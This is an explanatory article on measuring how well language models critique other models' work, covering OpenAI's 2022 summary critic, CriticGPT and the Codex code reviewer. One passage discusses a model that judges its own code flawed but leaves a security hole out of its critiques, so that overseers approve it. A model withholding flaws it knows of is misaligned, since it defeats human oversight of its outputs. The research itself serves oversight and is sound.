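# How well language models critique the work of other models, and how fast they are improving

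## What a critique is and how its quality is measured

A critique is a written claim that a piece of work has a particular flaw, including where the flaw is and why it is a flaw. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can critique summaries, computer programs, mathematical proofs and scientific papers, and researchers have spent several years testing how good these critiques are. The critic is the model or person that writes the critique. If a model wrote the work being critiqued, that model is the generator.

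The research has two practical motives. First, developers now train models partly on feedback from other models, so a critic's mistakes can pass into the next model. Second, people increasingly receive work that they cannot check alone, such as a long proof or a few thousand lines of code, and a critic that points to the faulty line might let them check it. Some institutions already use AI critics while this research continues. The AAAI-26 conference ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 main-track submissions, according to Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

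Suppose a shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 25% and later raises it by 25%. A model asked for the final price answers £80, reasoning that the two changes cancel. One critic replies "wrong". Another writes that the answer "should treat the percentages more carefully". A third writes that the increase applies to the reduced price of £60, so it adds £15, not £20, and the coat ends up at £75. All three are right that the answer is wrong, but only the third gives reasoning the reader can check.

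Judging how well models critique involves several questions: whether their critiques are correct, whether they are detailed enough to act on, whether they are as good as the critiques people write (and which people), and, if not, how soon they will be. A single score rarely answers them all, because a critic can do well on one and badly on another. For example, vague remarks are seldom false but hard to act on.

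### Verdict, location, reason and repair

The useful critique of the coat answer did four separate jobs:

- It gave a verdict, a bare judgement that the answer is wrong.
- It located the flaw in the step where the price goes back up. The usual term for this is localisation.
- It explained the flaw: 25% of £60 is not 25% of £80.
- It proposed a repair, £75.

Models often recognize that a proof is flawed without correctly identifying the error. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 350 algebra and number theory proofs written by an older model. It was right about whether the proof was sound 88.3% of the time, but it gave a fully correct answer, including the exact step of the first error in flawed proofs, only 72.3% of the time. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting on harder mathematics. The model rejected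 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when the reason and location also had to agree with the experts' analysis. So in roughly a quarter of its correct rejections, the reason or the location did not match that analysis.

A model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters, and two models each supply a set. Human experts prefer the second set, mainly because the first never names the product, uses hashtags and runs over the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also picks the second set, but because it has emoji, clear labels and a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters". It does not count the characters. Its reasons match none of the four points on the experts' list, while the larger o3, which reaches the same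 verdict, matches three. This difference matters for training because when the researchers rewarded judges for the verdict alone, the judges' reasons drifted further from the human ones.

A correct diagnosis can also lead to a useless repair. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, a 2026 study of models that build web pages, compares two critiques of a petition page on which visitors could not sign. One identified that the code confused opening the petition with signing it, and the resulting fix restored signing. The other recommended changing how a pop-up window closes. The model responsible for the repair made that change as recommended, but the page stayed broken.

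A critique's verdict can be a misleading measure of its quality. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had people grade critiques from an earlier test that scored only the verdict. They rated 26.0% of the critiques as poor despite having the right verdict, and 14.6% as good even though the verdict did not match.

### Counting criticisms

Scoring a critique, rather than a verdict, requires first deciding what to count. A long critique usually mixes true and false claims. According to the rating guide in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), adding a badly wrong claim to a good critique typically lowers its correctness but does not change its strength. Most careful studies therefore divide critiques into smaller units. Kim and colleagues count individual criticisms, each directed at one aspect of a paper. In *The Critique of Critique* (2024), Sun, Li and colleagues use a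 smaller unit, the smallest piece of information that stands on its own.

Two numbers follow. Precision is the share of a critic's criticisms that are correct. Recall is the share of the flaws in the work that the critic finds. Take a critic that makes 10 criticisms of a report with 12 flaws, and suppose that 6 of the criticisms are correct and each hits a different flaw. Precision is 6/10, or 0.60, and recall is 6/12, or 0.50. The usual way to combine them is F1, their harmonic mean:

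F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

An ordinary average would also give 0.55 here. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 is well below the ordinary average, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. GPT-5.4 reviewed human-written scientific papers with a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 26.6% in Kim and colleagues' benchmark, where a criticism must be correct, significant and well supported. The ordinary average is about 60%, while F1 is 41.4%. Recall was low partly because the instructions allowed at most five criticisms per paper. With a limit of fifteen, recall rose to 42.3% and precision did not fall.

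A deeper problem with recall is that nobody knows how many flaws a real piece of work contains. The 12 in the example was assumed. In practice, the denominator is a list of flaws that somebody else found, so a critic gets no credit for finding a flaw that isn't on the list. In Kim and colleagues' study, about 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing in any human review of the same paper, and experts judged 81.8% of those to be correct.

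F1 scores also measure different things in different papers. *CriticBench* (2024) computes F1 over verdicts, so its precision is the share of answers flagged as wrong that really are wrong. Kong and colleagues report a "balanced F1", which combines accuracy on valid proofs with accuracy on invalid ones. Neither score is comparable with an F1 computed over individual criticisms. The term "false positive" is even more confusing, because *SLMJury* (2026) uses it for accepting a wrong answer and other authors use it for rejecting a right one. "False alarm", meaning a reported flaw that doesn't exist, is safer.

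### Why the share of flawed work matters

A critic's false alarms matter more when most of the work it reviews is sound. Suppose a critic flags 90% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. If 90 out of 100 answers are flawed, it flags 81 flawed answers and 2 sound ones. If only 10 are flawed, it flags 9 flawed answers and 18 sound ones, so two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

| Flawed answers among 100 | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
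|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 10 | 45 of 55, about 82% |
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 9 of 27, one third |

The critic is the same in every row. If a share *p* of the work is flawed, and the critic flags a share *r* of the flawed work and a share *f* of the sound work, then the share of its flags that are correct is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is small enough, false alarms far outnumber correct flags because most of the work is sound.

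Real critics have rates much like these. Of the 350 proofs in the *FaithSieve* test, 197 were flawed. GPT-5.4 flagged 189 of those and 33 of the 153 sound ones, so 85% of its flags were right. If only a tenth of the proofs had been flawed and it had flagged flawed and sound proofs at the same rates, about 33% of its flags would have been right. Test sets tend to contain a lot of flawed work, because researchers want errors to look for, so a critic's precision may be higher on a test than in everyday use. As generators improve and errors become rarer, a larger share of an unchanged critic's flags will be wrong, and its users will think it is getting worse.

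### How anyone knows that a critique is correct

All these numbers depend on being able to tell a correct criticism from an incorrect one. Researchers have five main ways of doing this, each with a serious weakness.

The most direct way to measure a critique's quality is to ask experts, but this is slow and their ratings are not fully reliable. In Kim and colleagues' study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.28. Kappa was low because the experts rated most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, judging by the reported kappa. An alternative statistic that copes better with such lopsided ratings was 0.82. The experts seem to agree that most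 criticisms are correct but agree much less on which ones aren't. Raters also have biases. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who checked chains of moral reasoning reported more errors in flawless chains when the final verdict was wrong, and they noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions.

Testers can measure a critic without relying on a rater's opinion by planting errors in the work and seeing whether the critic finds them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), for instance, altered page numbers in legal citations. GPT-5 passed some of the altered citations and claimed that the cited page contained the supporting words, evidently without having checked. Planted errors may not resemble the ones authors make unintentionally, and could be easier or harder to spot. The work may also contain unintentional errors that the tester doesn't know about, in which case a correct criticism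 counts as a false alarm.

A critic can also catch planted errors by objecting to everything. To guard against this, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, test critics on pairs of questions with the same answer, which cites an old technical standard. One question is about a date after a newer standard replaced it, so the citation is wrong, and the other is about an earlier date, when the citation was still correct. A critic gets credit for catching the error only if it says that the standard has been replaced. In a pilot run, one model flagged almost every old citation, whatever date the question was about.

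An answer key, meaning a list of known flaws or correct answers, makes scoring easy to repeat. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) counts a reported error only if it identifies the same specific defect that expert referees found. This treats the referees' list as correct and complete, which is a large assumption. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reference solutions are wrong for 11% of HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, and about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step judgements on mathematics. In one audit the survey cites, 38.5% of 226,000 responses that an automatic checker had rejected were correct, mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Scores also depend on which errors the key records. Kong and colleagues asked their experts to separate fatal errors from recoverable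 ones, since the earliest error in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it. A critic that ignores a slip in notation and identifies the fatal gap would fail under a key that records only the earliest error.

Another approach, used by Tang and colleagues, scores a critique by whether the corrected solution that comes with it is right. This is appealing because many users want a repair. But a strong model can ignore the flawed solution and solve the problem from scratch, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge and try to prevent with careful prompts and a later check. Models can also repair failures just by trying again. In *Seq@K* (2026), three models repaired 31% to 39% of the criteria they had failed when they made fresh attempts without feedback, and 70% to 77% with feedback from a critic that had the scoring rubric. Feedback from a critic without the rubric helped two of the models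 somewhat, but Claude Opus 4.7 repaired fewer criteria with it (26%) than with no feedback (37%). A repair score is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without a no-critique comparison. A failed repair also doesn't show that the critique was bad, because the model receiving it may not act on it, which is the main point of *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026).

Finally, researchers can have another model judge the critiques. This works well when the judge has a reliable reference to compare against. Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to grade critiques against the experts' analysis, and it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. When the same model had to find the errors itself, it rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs. Matching a critique to a known flaw is evidently far easier than finding the flaw. Lan, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with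 GPT-4 in *CRITICEVAL*. Its ratings of critiques tracked human ratings closely when it had human-checked reference critiques, and considerably less well without them.

Some models seem able to judge critiques well without an answer key. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with Kim and colleagues' experts on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. But this figure may overstate the model's ability. The experts rated more than four in five criticisms correct, so a judge that approved everything would not have done much worse.

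### Which people, and how soon

A human baseline is the score of people on the same task under stated conditions, and it depends heavily on those conditions. In Kim and colleagues' study, 92.3% of the criticisms from the best-rated human reviewer of each paper were correct, against 79.1% for the worst-rated. GPT-5.2 scored 86.2%, so it was correct more often than the worst-rated reviewers but less often than the best-rated. The best-rated reviewer is a demanding standard because the scientists picked that person from three after reading and rating the reviews, which an author submitting a paper cannot do in advance.

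Studies mention expertise more often than any other condition, but define it least. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them, because "expert" alone is hard to interpret. Time and pay matter too. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology test unrelated to critique, is a good model of disclosure. Its baseline comes from people with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, who had at most five hours per task, received $200 for each task they finished, and could not use AI. These details let readers question the baseline, for example by arguing that a flat fee rewards finishing over thoroughness.

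Differences in instructions are easy to overlook when comparing critics. In Kim and colleagues' study, the models were told to write up to five criticisms, each with quoted evidence, and averaged 4.2. The human reviewers wrote for a journal editor, had no such limit, and averaged 8.8. A journal reviewer also aims to help an editor reach a decision rather than to list every error. If a model finds more planted errors than such a reviewer, their different assignments may explain the result as much as any difference in ability.

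Measuring how fast models are improving requires scores for successive models on the same test, scored in the same way. Even then, the answer can depend on the measure. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, precision on Kim and colleagues' benchmark rose from 88.9% to 93.8% while recall fell from 32.3% to 26.6%, so the newer model is better by precision but worse by recall. Some measures also stop distinguishing between models sooner than others. In the study with the advertisements for Tips, the leading models all scored near the top on verdicts, but even the best of them recovered only about 40% of the reasons that human experts gave.

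## Critiques of summaries: OpenAI's 2022 experiment

In June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to critique summaries, then tested whether people found more flaws when they could read the critiques. Newer models have long since surpassed theirs, so the scores don't show how well models critique today. The design is still useful because it included a control group, summaries with deliberate flaws, and a way to measure whether a model can explain the flaws it detects.

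OpenAI was trying to solve a problem with training models to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters overlook some kind of flaw, the model can learn to write answers that look good but contain it. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the work, gives the examples of bugs in a codebase and factual errors in a long essay. A critic might point out flaws that raters would have missed, provided that checking a critique is easier than finding the flaw. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that this won't always be true. An argument about how to solve climate change, for example, may depend on economic questions that are very hard to settle.

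### Teaching a model to critique

The task was topic-based summarization, in which a summary answers a narrow question about a text, such as what a story's setting is. OpenAI's contractors (called "labellers" in the paper) wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries for more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and web articles. A model trained on these then wrote summaries, which the labellers critiqued. One sample story is about a quiet king named Steve who does all the work himself. The summary places it in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is the video game Minecraft.

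Each critique had to make a single, specific point, which ruled out remarks like "This answer could be better". Labellers graded severity on four levels, from minor to critical, and sorted the critiques by type. The two main types were coverage (something the summary leaves out) and accuracy (something it gets wrong).

OpenAI took a model already trained to predict text from a large collection and trained it further to imitate what the labellers had written, including about 15,000 critiques of topic-based summaries. The same model also learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had any flaw, judge whether a critique was helpful, and rewrite summaries. Because one model did all of these tasks, whatever knowledge was available for writing summaries was also available for critiquing them. But OpenAI acknowledged in the paper that a model trained to imitate labellers is unlikely to produce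 a critique that none of them would have written.

Labellers found the resulting critic's critiques helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, but substantially less often than those of the people it imitated. The critic also repeated itself. For a summary about Noël Oakeshott's family, four of its eight critiques were just requests for her children's names.

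### What labellers found with and without help

In the main test, labellers were asked to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could, with no time limit. In one condition they worked alone. In the other they saw up to eight critiques from the model, ordered by how helpful the model rated them, and could adopt any with a click and then edit it. The summaries came from three sources: the model, a labeller writing honestly, and the same labeller trying to hide a flaw. Six labellers worked on each question, one for each combination of source and condition, and none had seen the passage before.

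Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws, and the increase appeared for all three kinds of summary. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Critiques of every severity and type became more frequent, but minor critiques increased more than major or critical ones, and critiques of coverage increased more than those of accuracy or any other type. The critic was therefore most useful for pointing out small omissions, which are probably the easiest flaws to find in a summary of a paragraph or less.

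Most of the critiques in the assisted condition came from the model, and labellers edited only 15.3% of these. That could mean the critiques were good as they stood, or just that accepting them was easier than rewriting them. Assisted labellers adopted about as many critiques as unassisted labellers wrote. Since the assisted total was about one and a half times as large, assisted labellers must have written roughly half as many critiques of their own. They may have had fewer flaws left to find, or they may have looked less hard.

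The model's critiques hardly changed how long labellers spent on each task. In an early trial, labellers working alone took an average of 6.27 minutes and found 0.74 flaws per summary. With four critiques they took 5.82 minutes and found 1.06 flaws, and with eight they took 6.26 minutes and found 1.31. So labellers could have adopted only one or two of the eight suggestions on a typical summary. A model whose critiques are mostly wrong, trivial or repetitive can still be useful if a person can discard the bad ones quickly.

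Longer lists of critiques are only an improvement if the critiques are valid, and labellers shown eight suggestions might accept false ones. The misleading summaries made it possible to check this, because their writers had recorded the flaw they hid. These writers then judged whether other labellers had found the flaw and whether the critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With the model's critiques |
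|---|---|---|
| How often labellers found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The first row is recall on planted errors and the second is precision, so help raised recall with almost no loss of precision. Labellers found the hidden flaw two-thirds more often with help (the paper's introduction gives 50%). Both rates have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is quite uncertain. The difference in the last row is within the margin of error. Even with help, labellers missed the hidden flaw more than half the time.

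One of these summaries described the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. In a phrase about preventing criminal offences, the summary's author had replaced "the police service" with "the judges". The unassisted labeller criticised two omissions but missed the change, while the assisted labeller adopted the model's critique of that phrase.

A careful reader could have caught this without help. Checking one of these summaries takes a person at most about ten minutes, and the labellers came from the same pool of people whose critiques the model had learned to imitate. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making the labellers more careful. The original motive was to help people judge work that they can't check by themselves, and this task was too easy to test whether critiques do that.

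### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders and colleagues trained five models of increasing capability and had them critique their own summaries. A model may find flaws it failed to avoid, because recognizing a mistake is often easier than avoiding one. Labellers found nothing to criticize in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in over 30% of the best models', so the larger models' flaws were rarer and harder to spot. Yet the larger models more often produced a helpful critique of their own flawed summaries. This trend was less consistent on simpler artificial tasks, and results from five models in 2022 aren't enough to show whether models today are improving as quickly at critiquing as at generating.

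Larger models could also use their critiques to improve their summaries, while small models gained little or nothing. But it isn't clear that the critiques were worth the computation. When the researchers had a model rewrite a summary eight times without a critique and kept the best version, the results were competitive with those from using critiques, and possibly better.

The most original part of the paper compares three abilities:

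- Generation (G) is writing a good answer.
- Discrimination (D) is telling whether an answer is flawed, without giving reasons.
- Critique (C) is writing a critique that shows a person what the flaw is.

Writing summaries and criticizing them have no common scale, so it's hard to say which a model does better. The researchers therefore used each ability to choose an answer and compared the quality of the chosen answers. For generation (G), they took a single answer from the model. For discrimination (D), they took two answers and kept the one the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. For critique (C), they took two answers, had the model critique both, and kept the one whose critique a person judged less severe. An invalid critique counted as the least severe.

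One way to score the chosen answer is by how often it beats a random one from the same pair. Choosing at random scores 50%. Choosing perfectly scores only 75%, because half the time the random answer is already the better one, and the resulting tie counts as half a win. The gaps are the differences between the scores:

GD gap = D − G

GC gap = C − G

CD gap = D − C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 50%, D is 62% and C is 57%. The GD gap of 12 points means the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. The GC gap of 7 points means a person who reads the model's critiques can do this too, but less well. The remaining 5 points are the CD gap, the part of the model's discrimination that its critiques don't convey.

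On summaries, all three gaps were positive, and none shrank as models got larger. The GD and GC gaps may have grown slightly, which is good news because the verdicts and critiques of larger models were at least as useful for choosing between their answers as those of smaller models were. The CD gap stayed about the same.

The paper also covers four artificial tasks on which a program could check every answer and critique: adding six-digit numbers, solving logic puzzles, sorting words alphabetically and answering multiple-choice questions about a text. The CD gap may have shrunk with model size on most of these tasks, but it moved the other way on the reading questions. The gap was negative on addition and the reading questions, meaning that critiques were a better guide than verdicts. The researchers suspect this is because the checker throws out invalid critiques, so a doubtful objection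 does no harm if it's wrong, whereas nobody corrects a wrong verdict.

OpenAI took the gap on summaries as a worrying sign that its models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate". For example, a model might write code with a security hole and judge the code flawed, but never mention the hole in its critiques. People who rely on those critiques would approve the code, and training on their approval would encourage more code like it.

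I think it would be a mistake, though, to read the CD gap as proof of concealment.

A person can tell a cat from a dog and still struggle to explain how. A model's verdict can also depend on indirect cues. The paper points out that the model might recognize a labeller's writing style and mark the summary as flawed because that labeller's summaries often are. The verdict may well be right, but the model has not found a flaw to describe in a critique.

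Bad luck might also explain part of the gap, since C depends on a single critique of each answer. People chose better when they saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but still seemed to do worse than the model's own verdicts. In another test, which used pairs of honest and misleading summaries, the model's estimate of whether a summary was flawed picked out the honest one more reliably than its rating of its own best critique did, however many critiques it chose from. The researchers caution that its ratings of critiques may favour nit-picking over serious criticism.

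Much stronger models probably still have a gap of this kind. In a 2026 test by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected invalid proofs more often than it correctly explained why they were invalid, although that test measured the gap differently from OpenAI's experiment.

### Weak critics in 2023

The labellers in OpenAI's experiment could ignore a bad critique. Three studies from late 2023 tested models without that safeguard, and the results were poor.

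Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, had models judge answers to school mathematics problems, programming tasks and factual questions. On code, the strongest pretrained model, Google's PaLM-2-L, was right 54.14% of the time, barely better than guessing. The test was demanding, because the models could not run the code and the researchers had picked faulty programs that passed most of their tests. But it was also lenient in that only the verdict counted, so the share of fully correct critiques can't have been any higher. (Their benchmark is called CriticBench, like the separate 2024 one.)

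*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could find the first wrong step in chains of reasoning about simple tasks, such as sorting words. GPT-4 did best, with 52.87% correct, whereas people with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. Correcting mistakes was less of a problem. When the researchers supplied the location of the mistake and had PaLM 2 continue from there, it corrected 44% of its wrong answers on a task about tracking objects as they change places, compared with 20% when it restarted from a random step.

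*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 became less accurate when it reviewed its own work. On 200 school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. When an answer key was used to stop it from changing correct answers, its accuracy rose to 97.5%.

Huang and colleagues' result shows why the share of flawed work matters. GPT-4 started with 191 right answers and only 9 wrong ones, so even a low rate of false alarms would have lost it more right answers than it could gain by correcting the wrong ones. Critiques could help people in 2022 but hurt GPT-4 in 2023 because the labellers discarded most of the suggestions they saw, while GPT-4 had only its own judgement to decide which of its objections to act on.

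All of these models are now obsolete, but finding errors remained difficult for later models for some time. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a 2025 collection of tougher versions of older reasoning tasks, replaced a task in which models close brackets with one in which they find mistakes in attempts to do so. Models, at least small ones, can still be particularly weak at critiquing their own work. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, only two of the models judged their own reasoning better than that of other models. OpenAI's next major critic, CriticGPT, critiqued program code instead of summaries. A missed flaw in code can be much more serious.

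## Code review: from CriticGPT to reviewers in daily use

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program and comments on any lines that look wrong. Programmers did much of this in public long before language models existed, so researchers have plenty of human critiques to compare with those of models. Many disputes about code are also easy to settle, because running the program often reveals a real bug.

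*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, an OpenAI model based on GPT-4 that critiques code from ChatGPT. Like the 2022 summary experiment, it was meant to help the people who rate answers for training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and training pushes ChatGPT towards answers that the reward model scores highly. CriticGPT is now several generations out of date, but the experiment is still one of the few to measure a critic's false claims as carefully as its successes.

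### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Unlike the 2022 critic, which imitated people's critiques, CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of critiques, so it could in principle write better ones than the raters would have. The training had four steps:

1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, edited it to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. Contractors could run an existing critic on the code, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
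2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description of the bug. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem. They also rated its overall quality.
3. A reward model learned to predict the ratings of overall quality.
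4. The critic wrote new critiques, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring critiques more likely.

Planting bugs is laborious, but it makes the ratings much more reliable. A rater who doesn't know what is wrong with a program can't easily tell whether a critique missed something important. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed considerably more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs also did much worse in automated tests. But a critic trained this way learns to look for the kinds of bug that contractors like to plant, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones.

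A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs and also raises more false alarms. OpenAI didn't know which balance would be best for its raters, and training a separate critic for each would have been expensive. Instead, the researchers devised a search procedure that adjusts the balance after training, which they called Force Sampling Beam Search. It forces the critic to start a comment by quoting a passage of the code, and generates four versions of what follows. It keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest, forces each to quote another passage and comment on it, and carries on in this way for four rounds. That gives 28 candidate critiques, 4 from the first round and 8 from each of the other three. The procedure then picks the candidate with the highest total:

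total = reward model's score + *λ* × number of quoted passages

The number *λ* is the amount each comment adds to a critique's total score. As a made-up example, suppose that before this addition a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five scores 0.4. If *λ* is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher. If *λ* is 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one ranks higher. The standard setting produced four comments on average.

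### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

The researchers used two sets of buggy code. One contained planted bugs held out from training. The other contained natural errors from ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked down with a clear explanation of the problem. The natural errors were easier for people to spot than the planted ones, as expected, since a person had already spotted each of them. The planted bugs were more severe, but they resembled the critic's training data.

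The human critics came from the same pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractor's in 63% of comparisons on natural errors, with ties counting as half, and in more than 80% on planted bugs.

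CriticGPT also caught a much larger share of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Ordinary ChatGPT did too when researchers prompted it for a critique, which means CriticGPT's special training wasn't necessary to beat these reviewers. The training still helped a good deal, since by a rough extrapolation, matching CriticGPT without it would have taken a model pre-trained with about 30 times as much compute.

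McAleese and colleagues found that the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments. Gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, were the second reason, and the difficulty of the bugs was the third. Some of the difference probably reflects effort, since a reviewer who stops after two comments may be able to find a third bug but see no reason to keep looking. The researchers also thought that some people could surely outperform their models. They compared CriticGPT with the contractors OpenAI was paying to rate ChatGPT's code, which is the right comparison for OpenAI's purpose but doesn't show how CriticGPT would have done against an expert.

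CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT but many more than the human contractors. In one published example, a function is supposed to open files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir_old". CriticGPT noticed this flaw, but it also complained that the function opens files only for reading, which might create "unintended vulnerabilities", although nobody had asked for anything else.

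The best-known result comes from answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. CriticGPT critiqued a large number of these without the search procedure. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said that the critique had identified something that substantially lowered the rating. The share among all "flawless" answers must be lower, unless the critic objected to every one. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the critic having picked out the worse answers, and some from raters trusting the critiques too readily. Still, most of these tasks had nothing to do with code, the only thing CriticGPT had learned to critique, so its training evidently carried over to other subjects.

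The researchers also revisited the 2022 experiment's question of whether models notice flaws that their critiques leave out. They trained separate models to judge whether a contractor had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model's verdicts are therefore a poor guide to the upper limit of what its critiques could reveal.

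### People and CriticGPT together

In another condition, contractors started from a CriticGPT critique, which they could edit freely. They commonly kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added their own. These teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and about as comprehensive as the model's. The teams made fewer false claims than the model, but more than people working alone.

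The deletions probably explain this. The model listed many possible bugs, and the contractor crossed out some that weren't real, which reduced false alarms while keeping most of the recall. At the same level of comprehensiveness, teams made fewer false claims than the model did at any setting of the search procedure. But raters didn't like the teams' critiques any better overall than CriticGPT's. They preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

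In an experiment reported in the paper's appendix, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a difficult competitive programming problem passed all the tests, without running any code. CriticGPT-style critiques of both solutions didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. I find this result at least as informative as the 63%, because the experiment tested whether people reached the right verdict on problems hard enough that they needed help.

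The other tests used short pieces of code. Answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the critic never had to move between files. McAleese and colleagues didn't examine bugs spread across many lines, which are common in real software and can be hard to locate or explain. They also didn't test whether better critiques lead to a better ChatGPT, because that would have meant repeating its training with and without the better critiques.

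### The reviewers that OpenAI and Anthropic use

Most professional programmers work on a repository, the collection of files that make up a piece of software. To change it, they open a pull request, a proposal that shows the lines they want to add and remove, called the diff. A reviewer comments on the diff, and the author revises it until someone approves it and merges it into the repository.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding system. Maja Trębacz had also devised CriticGPT's search procedure. The team considered earlier research, including CriticGPT, unsuitable for practical use, partly because most previous reviewers saw little more than the diff. The Codex reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. All the figures that follow are OpenAI's own.

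GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the repository and run code. With only the diff, it found plenty of important problems but was often wrong. For example, if a new line divides by the length of a list, a reviewer can't tell from the diff alone whether the list could ever be empty, so it has to guess or stay silent. With repository access and the ability to run code, it can look up where the list comes from and test the function with an empty list. Dedicated training then reduced the share of comments that human evaluators considered incorrect or unimportant.

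OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to raise precision. The team's reasoning is that programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, and a reviewer nobody uses catches nothing. They express the value of a comment as:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a serious bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another 10 minutes. If *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above about 21%. If catching a smaller problem saves only 6 minutes, *p* must be above about 94%. So a reviewer should raise a possible serious bug even when the comment is probably wrong, but mention a minor flaw only when the comment is almost certainly correct.

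The priorities are reversed when OpenAI uses automated checks to train models that write code. Missing an error then matters more than raising a false alarm, because nobody has to read the checks. OpenAI therefore treats training checks and code review as separate tasks, and warns that one model used for both could fail at both.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every one inside the company. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, though the people who react may not be typical.

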